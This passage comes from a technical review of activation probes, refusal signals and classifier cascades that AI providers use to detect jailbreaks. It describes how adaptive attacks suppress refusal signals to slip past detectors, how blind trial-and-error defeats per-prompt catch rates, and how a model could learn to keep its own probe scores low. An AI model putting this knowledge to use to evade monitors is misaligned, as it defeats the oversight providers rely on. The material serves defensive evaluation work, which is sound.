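JBShield had an advantage here because it needs 30 example jailbreaks from each family and assumes that the provider knows which family it is facing. PAIR, which only requires sending prompts, produces natural-sounding text whose activations resemble those of harmless requests, so outlier detection has difficulty catching it. Outlier detection may also raise false alarms on harmless requests that differ from its calibration data, such as those in unusual formats, so a provider would need to calibrate it on varied traffic.

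Combining layers added little against the jailbreaks aimed at JBShield, since layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of them. The number of calibration examples mattered more. RTV caught only 79% with 10 examples of each kind, but at least 97% with 20 or more.

When an attacker knew every detail of RTV, including its threshold, the best attack evaded it and got harmful answers for 7 of 100 requests. The attack took an average of 514 optimisation steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. This is a substantial improvement, although Derya and Sunar tested only one model and one type of attack, with at most 600 steps per request. PAIR is an easier option for an attacker, because 42% of its prompts passed the detector without any adaptation.

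Their explanation for RTV's strength is less convincing than the result. They argue that an attacker faces a conflict because suppressing refusal makes a request's cosines less like those of harmless requests. But they define the refusal direction as pointing from harmless to harmful requests, so suppressing refusal should make a request look more harmless. The signs in their figures are the opposite of what this definition implies.

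### How to grade a robustness claim

"Robust to jailbreaks" can describe very different tests. The table lists five, roughly in order of how hard they are to pass.

| Test | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed set of known attacks | The monitor detects those attacks | Whether it detects new ones |
| Replay of attacks made without the monitor | Attacks that beat the model still leave a signal | Whether attackers can adjust to the monitor |
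| Attacker who sees only blocks | Trial and error is slow or rarely works | What an attacker could do with more information |
| Attacker with full access | A specific method fails even with complete information | Whether another method or more computation would work |
| Paid human red-teaming | Skilled people failed within a stated time | What more time, money or expertise would achieve |

A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing detectors and for noticing when an update makes one worse, but developers can tune a detector to it, often without meaning to. A good result is stronger evidence when the detector has never been trained on the attack families in the test. Evaluators should also include harmless prompts in the same format and report how many of the attacks work on the monitored model.

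In a replay test, researchers attack the model with no monitor running, then check whether the monitor would have caught the prompts that worked. RTV's result on the 164 jailbreaks aimed at JBShield comes from a replay test, and Alfano and colleagues ran one on their cyber-misuse probe. A high catch rate shows that prompts can get past the model without getting past the monitor. But the attacker had no reason to avoid the monitor, so the catch rate will probably fall once attackers know about it.

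An attacker who sees only whether a request was blocked can keep changing it until one version gets through. If each version has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. The catch rate per prompt is therefore a poor measure of protection against this attacker, and testers should report how many attempts a success takes. After being adapted to Gradient Cuff, an attack that needed only the model's replies cut the detection rate on Vicuna by about half. A provider can make such attacks harder by limiting repeated attempts from one account, or by logging flags without showing them to the user.

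### When the attacker has full access

A detector's results on easier tests can be almost useless for predicting how it will perform against an attacker with full access. Zhang and colleagues set several detectors to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, then compared how often each caught ordinary GCG attacks with how often it caught attacks designed to evade it. The table includes their own detector, MTK.

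| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught, Llama 2 7B | Adapted attacks caught, Vicuna 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The adapted attacks on HiddenDetect still drew harmful answers from Llama 2 in 81% of cases and from Vicuna in 90%. A provider that relied on the 83% figure would have had almost no protection against this attacker.

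MTK, like RTV, looks for unusual patterns across layers. At each layer, it ranks 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. It flags the new prompt if these ranks differ from the pattern for harmless prompts. MTK held up much better, but the comparison favours it. An attacker can optimise directly against the other detectors' scores but not against MTK's ranking, so Zhang and colleagues had to use approximations. They also designed the attacks on their own detector, and somebody else might find a better approximation.

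Their estimate of how often attacks both succeed and escape detection may also be inaccurate. For MTK on Llama 2, they multiply the 72% attack success rate by the 24% of prompts that MTK missed to get 17%, which is correct only if MTK is equally likely to miss successful and failed attacks. If it misses mainly the successful ones, as a refusal monitor might, the true figure could be as high as 24%. The SALO researchers avoided this problem by counting successful, undetected attacks directly.

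Full access is a realistic assumption for a monitor on an open-weight model whose design is public. For a closed model, it is a worst case, but it still matters because an attacker can prepare prompts on an open model and try them elsewhere. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 often worked on Qwen, while few made for Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. In a full-access test, evaluators should report the number of optimisation steps and try several balances between evading the monitor and getting a harmful answer. They should also include more than one type of attack, since Chua and colleagues found that different attacks suppress different signals.

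Paid human red-teaming covers some of what automated tests miss, because people can combine methods, notice odd behaviour and invent attacks that no one has automated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used this kind of test, while the evaluations of SALO, RTV and MTK rely on automated attacks. A useful report states how many people took part, how long they worked, what access they had and what they were paid for finding. If they were paid only for getting a complete answer to a dangerous question, for example, a good result doesn't show that the monitor stops partial answers.

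All five tests assume a human attacker outside the model. The model itself could also try to evade monitoring, and Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would work in that case. They are particularly concerned about using probe scores in training, which could reward a model for keeping its score low.

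## Comparing and combining the signal with external classifiers

Large providers already run external classifiers. A refusal signal is worth adding only if it catches requests that those classifiers miss or lets the provider run them less often. The best evidence on both points comes from probes built for commercial systems, but those probes measure harm rather than refusal.

### What carries over from harm probes

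A refusal signal reflects what the monitored model is likely to do, whereas a harm probe learns from examples labelled according to a written policy, regardless of whether the monitored model would refuse them. The amount of training data also differs. Arditi and colleagues needed only a few hundred instructions to find a refusal direction, while Reflection AI, a company that develops open models, trained its harm probe on more than a million labelled passages.

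Refusal signals, like harm probes, add little computation because both use numbers that the model computes anyway. Most of the lessons about long inputs, serving and upkeep also apply to refusal signals, but the probes' accuracy doesn't carry over. In Goren and colleagues' tests, the refusal direction stopped hardly any attacks by itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found a similar limit for another signal that needs no labelled training. They selected individual neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

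Most direct comparisons between refusal signals and external classifiers use old classifiers, such as the version of LlamaGuard that MULI beat in 2024. Anthropic, Reflection AI and Google DeepMind did not include a refusal score in their detector comparisons, so it is unknown how one would rank against the classifiers providers use now.

### How Anthropic trains its probe

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token t, it joins the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector, ψ, and computes

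z_t = w · ψ_t + b

During training, the researchers average this score over the last 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. At runtime they use an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running average and requires storing only one number.

The labels cause a difficulty, because each one covers a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless question, and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm during the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers avoid this by giving each token's error a weight:

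weight_t = exp(z̄_t) / sum of exp(z̄) over all tokens in the exchange

Here z̄ is the averaged score. If three tokens have averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with little effect on the loss, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm dominates the loss. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got past the probe, and using both worked best.

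About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe when it used every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer. HiddenDetect did better with a selected range of layers than with all of them, probably because it adds up the layers' scores, while a trained probe can learn which layers to ignore.

### Cost and accuracy against a text classifier

The researchers estimate how much computation such a probe needs for Gemma 3 27B, using 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Projecting one layer's activation onto a refusal direction would take only about 8,200.

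The researchers compared the detectors' accuracy on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons-related information. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe missed fewer attacks than a classifier built on a small internal model, and only slightly more than one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a large improvement on earlier work at Anthropic, where linear probes only matched a classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

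The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. A threshold set on WildChat does little to prevent this, because few ordinary conversations resemble a biologist's questions. Legitimate researchers might therefore notice a difference despite the near parity on attacks.

The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did with each other, even though the probe was trained on another classifier's labels and might have learned the same mistakes. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights for these averages on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier, so the choice of weights explains little of the improvement.

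A refusal score might agree with a text classifier even less, since it depends on the monitored model's training as well as the request. Lower agreement would help only if the score were informative. A random number would also be uncorrelated with the classifier, but adding it would make the classifier worse.

### Screening with a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. Its average cost per exchange is

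cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

Anthropic's first cascade used two text classifiers. The first needed about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Replacing the first stage with a probe removes nearly all of the 0.33. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls to about 0.055 units, which is the eightfold reduction that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports.

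In the newer system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores each exchange while the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tested this on real traffic in December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would escalate 55,000 and the whole system would refuse 500, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges pass the second check. A provider could not refuse every exchange the probe escalates, but running a second check on them is practical.

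Both stages evaluate the reply together with the request. Attackers had beaten earlier classifiers that checked only the request or only the reply, using exchanges in which neither looked harmful by itself. Such attacks can also make the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

Anthropic paid people up to $35,000 to find attacks that worked across eight dangerous questions. The table counts attacks that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

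| System | Compute, relative to the oldest system | Attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

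About 1,736 hours of red-teaming produced one attack on the newest system, which took 30 hours to find. No attack answered all eight questions at that level of detail.

The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust per attempt, the newest would still do this well or better about 15% of the time by chance. The guarded model, half the questions and the payment rules also changed between tests. Paid testing can also miss attacks. Experts outside the programme found attacks that worked on every question against the cascade of two text classifiers, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

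### Why a refusal signal should not be the only first stage

A cascade misses any attack that its first stage doesn't escalate, so an attacker who keeps the first stage's score below the escalation threshold evades the cascade, however good the second classifier is. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%.

This is a serious problem for refusal signals because successful jailbreaks tend to suppress them. If HiddenDetect had been the only first stage, hardly any of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues adapted to it would have reached the classifier. Disagreement between the two monitors helps when a provider averages their scores, but when both must flag an attack to stop it, any disagreement lets the attack through.

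A safer arrangement escalates an exchange when either the refusal signal or a harm probe crosses its threshold. The refusal signal can then add escalations but never remove them, so an attacker who suppresses it leaves the system no worse than if it used the harm probe alone. This arrangement does send more exchanges to the second-stage classifier. If each signal flags 5% of harmless traffic and the flags are independent, the classifier has to process 9.75% of that traffic.

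### A probe and text monitors on long tasks

Alfano and colleagues compared Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe with text monitors on agents' transcripts, which contain requests, reasoning, commands and results. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. It uses a recurrent network that updates its state at each token, so earlier messages can affect later scores.

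For training and testing, a language model divided each transcript into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. It then labelled each chunk by answering a series of questions about the company's cybersecurity policy. The main text monitor, a large open-weight model called Kimi K3, received the policy and scored each chunk in a single call. Both monitors had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts.

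| Flagged by the monitor | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Transcripts containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless transcripts | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful isolated requests | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless isolated cybersecurity requests | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The gap of 20 percentage points on harmful chunks partly reflects the probe's looser threshold, since the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. The probe still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared it with Kimi K3 across false-positive rates up to 10%. It scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

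The two were almost equally good at detecting harm somewhere in a transcript. The probe's main advantage was in locating the harm, which matters to a provider that wants to stop one harmful action and let the rest of the session continue, but much less to one that reviews accounts at the end of the day.

The probe had the advantage of training on a million chunks labeled by the same procedure that produced the test labels, while the text monitors had only written instructions. Alfano and colleagues did not test a text classifier trained on those chunks, so some of the probe's lead may come from its training data rather than from its use of activations.

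Text monitors did better on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. At a stricter setting, Kimi K3 caught 57.6% of harmful requests and flagged one of 750 harmless ones (0.13%). The probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests but flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. All three text monitors also flagged fewer ordinary coding sessions than the probe did (0% to 0.09%), although they scored whole sessions instead of each token.

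An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. In 66% of the transcripts containing harm, the probe's first alarm came before or during the first harmful chunk. In 28% it came later, and in 6% it never came. For a provider that wants to interrupt harm as it starts, the 66% is more relevant than the 94.1% of transcripts flagged at all.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts against Beam, or 8.27%. The probe would have flagged 1,171 of these successes before the answer began and another 24 during it. The remaining 87, or 0.56% of all attempts, still covered 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. Shade had also received no feedback from the probe.

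### What a probe costs to serve

The Iris probe needs about 690,000 operations per token, while Kimi K3 uses about 208 billion, some 300,000 times as many. The probe affects a running service more than its operation count suggests, because the software has to move activations, calculate scores and hold each token until its score arrives.

With 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four graphics processors (GPUs), putting the probe on one of those GPUs reduced output by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median time to finish a reply rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the output loss to 0.6% and the median finishing time to 3.50 seconds.

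The 0.6% figure excludes the extra GPU. Across all five GPUs, output per GPU was about 20% lower than without the probe, so sharing was more efficient in this test. A separate GPU would make more sense if it could score tokens for several copies of the model.

A provider could avoid most of the delay by reading a refusal score once, at the end of the prompt, because this would delay only the first token. But the provider could not then react to harm that appears later in the reply.

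### Inputs that break a probe

A probe that works well on data like its training set can fail when the form of the input changes. Kramár and colleagues examined this with cyberattack probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on attacks in other forms. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector missed, including Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted classifier.

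| Detector | Short attacks | Long prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks reworded by a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
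| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

Long prompts nearly disabled the first two probes. An attention probe gives each token a learned weight, α, and a learned value, v, then takes the weighted average. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, ten harmful tokens with 1,000 times the ordinary weight would still contribute only about 1% of the total. The ten-token version takes the average within each short stretch and keeps the highest one:

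score = highest value, over all ten-token windows, of (sum of α × v) / (sum of α)

Training on long prompts also prevents harmless tokens from diluting the signal, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory.

Neither remedy helped much against attacks that unfold over several turns or that another model has reworded. The prompted classifier missed far fewer of these, while the ten-token probe missed fewer known jailbreaks and long attacks. There is reason to combine the two detectors because their weaknesses differ, although on these results a provider that expects mostly reworded requests would benefit more from the prompted classifier.

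A probe's design affected its error more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best start on validation data typically lowered the weighted error by 0.003, while moving from the plain linear probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. They also used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with a language model, to search about 2,500 designs. The search independently produced designs that rely on the highest-scoring tokens.

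In their cascade, the probe decided the clear cases and the uncertain ones went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case also had a lower error than Flash alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than Flash at every level of cost, so a provider can't assume that the most capable model makes the best second stage.

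These results informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini services. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, a research digest, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe. However, Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A provider therefore still needs other defences, such as action against accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks.

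### Probes that use more compute on harder cases

A provider can also build a cascade inside the probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and adds terms that multiply the activation's values together. The probe computes these terms only when the earlier score is uncertain.

An invented example shows why the products help. Suppose two numbers, a and b, indicate harm only when both are high, and the probe stops if the probability of harm is below 20% or above 80%. The linear probe gives a score of −3 + a + b, and the second-order term adds 4ab. When a is 1 and b is 0, the linear score is −2, which means a 12% probability of harm, so the probe stops. When both are 1, the linear score is −1, or 27%, so the probe continues, and the second-order term raises the score to 3, or 95%.

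With thousands of numbers per activation, a separate weight for every product would take far too much memory. Oldfield and colleagues therefore write each added term as a sum of powers of projections:

term of degree k = sum over directions u_r of λ_r × (z · u_r)^k

Here z is the activation and λ_r is a learned weight. In the example, 4ab equals (a + b)² − (a − b)², so it needs only two directions. Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so the probe can stop at any degree and still give a usable score. The developer can also fix the degree for all traffic and raise it later without retraining the lower terms.

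The tests covered four models with up to 30 billion parameters and used WildGuardMix, a labelled collection that includes many adversarial prompts. For particular categories of harm on some models, the added terms improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe and up to 6% over small neural networks of the same size. Evaluating later terms only when needed gave about the same accuracy as evaluating all of them, with little more computation than the linear probe. The weights also identify which combinations of neurons raised the score, but this explanation is too technical for a reviewer to use in judging a request.

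The savings are small compared with those from avoiding a language model. An added term with 64 directions, on activations of 4,096 numbers, takes about half a million operations, far fewer than the 8 billion of a small classifier. The better reason to use such a probe is therefore accuracy, or fewer escalations. It would also need a different way of combining tokens for long inputs. Oldfield and colleagues average over the whole prompt, and such averaging made Kramár and colleagues' linear probe miss nearly every long attack.

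Another way to use more compute is to add an instruction about the monitoring task to the text before reading the activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this when the provider has enough compute, because the probe then needs less training data and generalises well. When compute is limited, it recommends sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. Probes on these features did better than probes on the raw activations.

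### Keeping the monitors working after an update

An external classifier can usually stay in place when the provider updates the monitored model because it reads text, but a probe can't because the new model's activations differ. For example, Llorente-Saguer's harm direction from a base model missed most harmful requests in the chat version.

The provider doesn't have to collect all its training data again, because labelled conversations can still be used after the model that produced them is replaced, though the resulting probe may be slightly less accurate. Alfano and colleagues trained Beam's probe partly on conversations that other models had written, by running the text through Beam and recording its activations. In one test, a probe trained on another model's transcripts scored 0.897 on Beam's transcripts, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's own, on the same scale from 0.5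 to 1.

New kinds of traffic affect a probe's performance more than which model wrote the text. A probe trained only on simulated attacks scored 0.698 on real traffic and transcripts from outside suppliers. Including examples from those sources in a training set of similar size raised the score to 0.836.

When a provider changes its policy, it can update a prompted classifier by giving it new instructions, but to update a harm probe it has to relabel examples and retrain the probe. A refusal signal changes only when the monitored model's tendency to refuse changes, so it won't reflect a policy that the model hasn't learned.

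After any of these changes, the provider should test the whole system as well as the detector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier itself was good.

| | First-token refusal probability | Refusal direction | Probe trained on harm labels | Model's own assessment | External classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
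| Access | Token probabilities | Activations | Activations | Text, plus the server's cache to keep it cheap | Text |
| Timing | Before the reply | Before or during the reply | Before or during the reply | After the reply | Before, during or after the reply |
| Added cost | Almost none | Almost none if read once | Little arithmetic, but some serving delay | A short instruction and a few output tokens | Another model has to process the text |
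| Blind spots shared with the monitored model | Jailbreaks that suppress refusal | Jailbreaks that suppress refusal | Harm that leaves little trace in the activations | Jailbreaks that also change the model's judgement | Fewer, unless the two models are closely related |
| Explanation | None | None | Where the score rose, but no reason | Category and reason | A reason, if the provider asks a general model for one |
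| After a model update | Check the openers and reset the threshold | Recalculate the direction and reset the threshold | Retrain on new activations, reusing labelled text | Test again and retrain if necessary | Usually keep it, but check the threshold |

### Adding reviewers that can investigate

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence of checks for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes run first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. The system looks for models and agents that act without authorisation, so it isn't evidence about harmful requests from users. But like a cascade, it starts with the check that needs the fewest resources and ends with the one that needs the most, human response.

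According to the forum post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, OpenAI's activation classifiers inspect every token the model generates. The post also raises the question of whether internal signals reveal anything that simpler monitoring of behaviour would miss. A provider can test this for a refusal signal by running it alongside its existing classifier without acting on the signal's flags. Reviewers would then judge a random sample of the exchanges that only the refusal signal flagged, without being told which monitor had flagged them. If hardly any were harmful, using the signal to choose which exchanges to escalate could still save money, but it would not improve detection.
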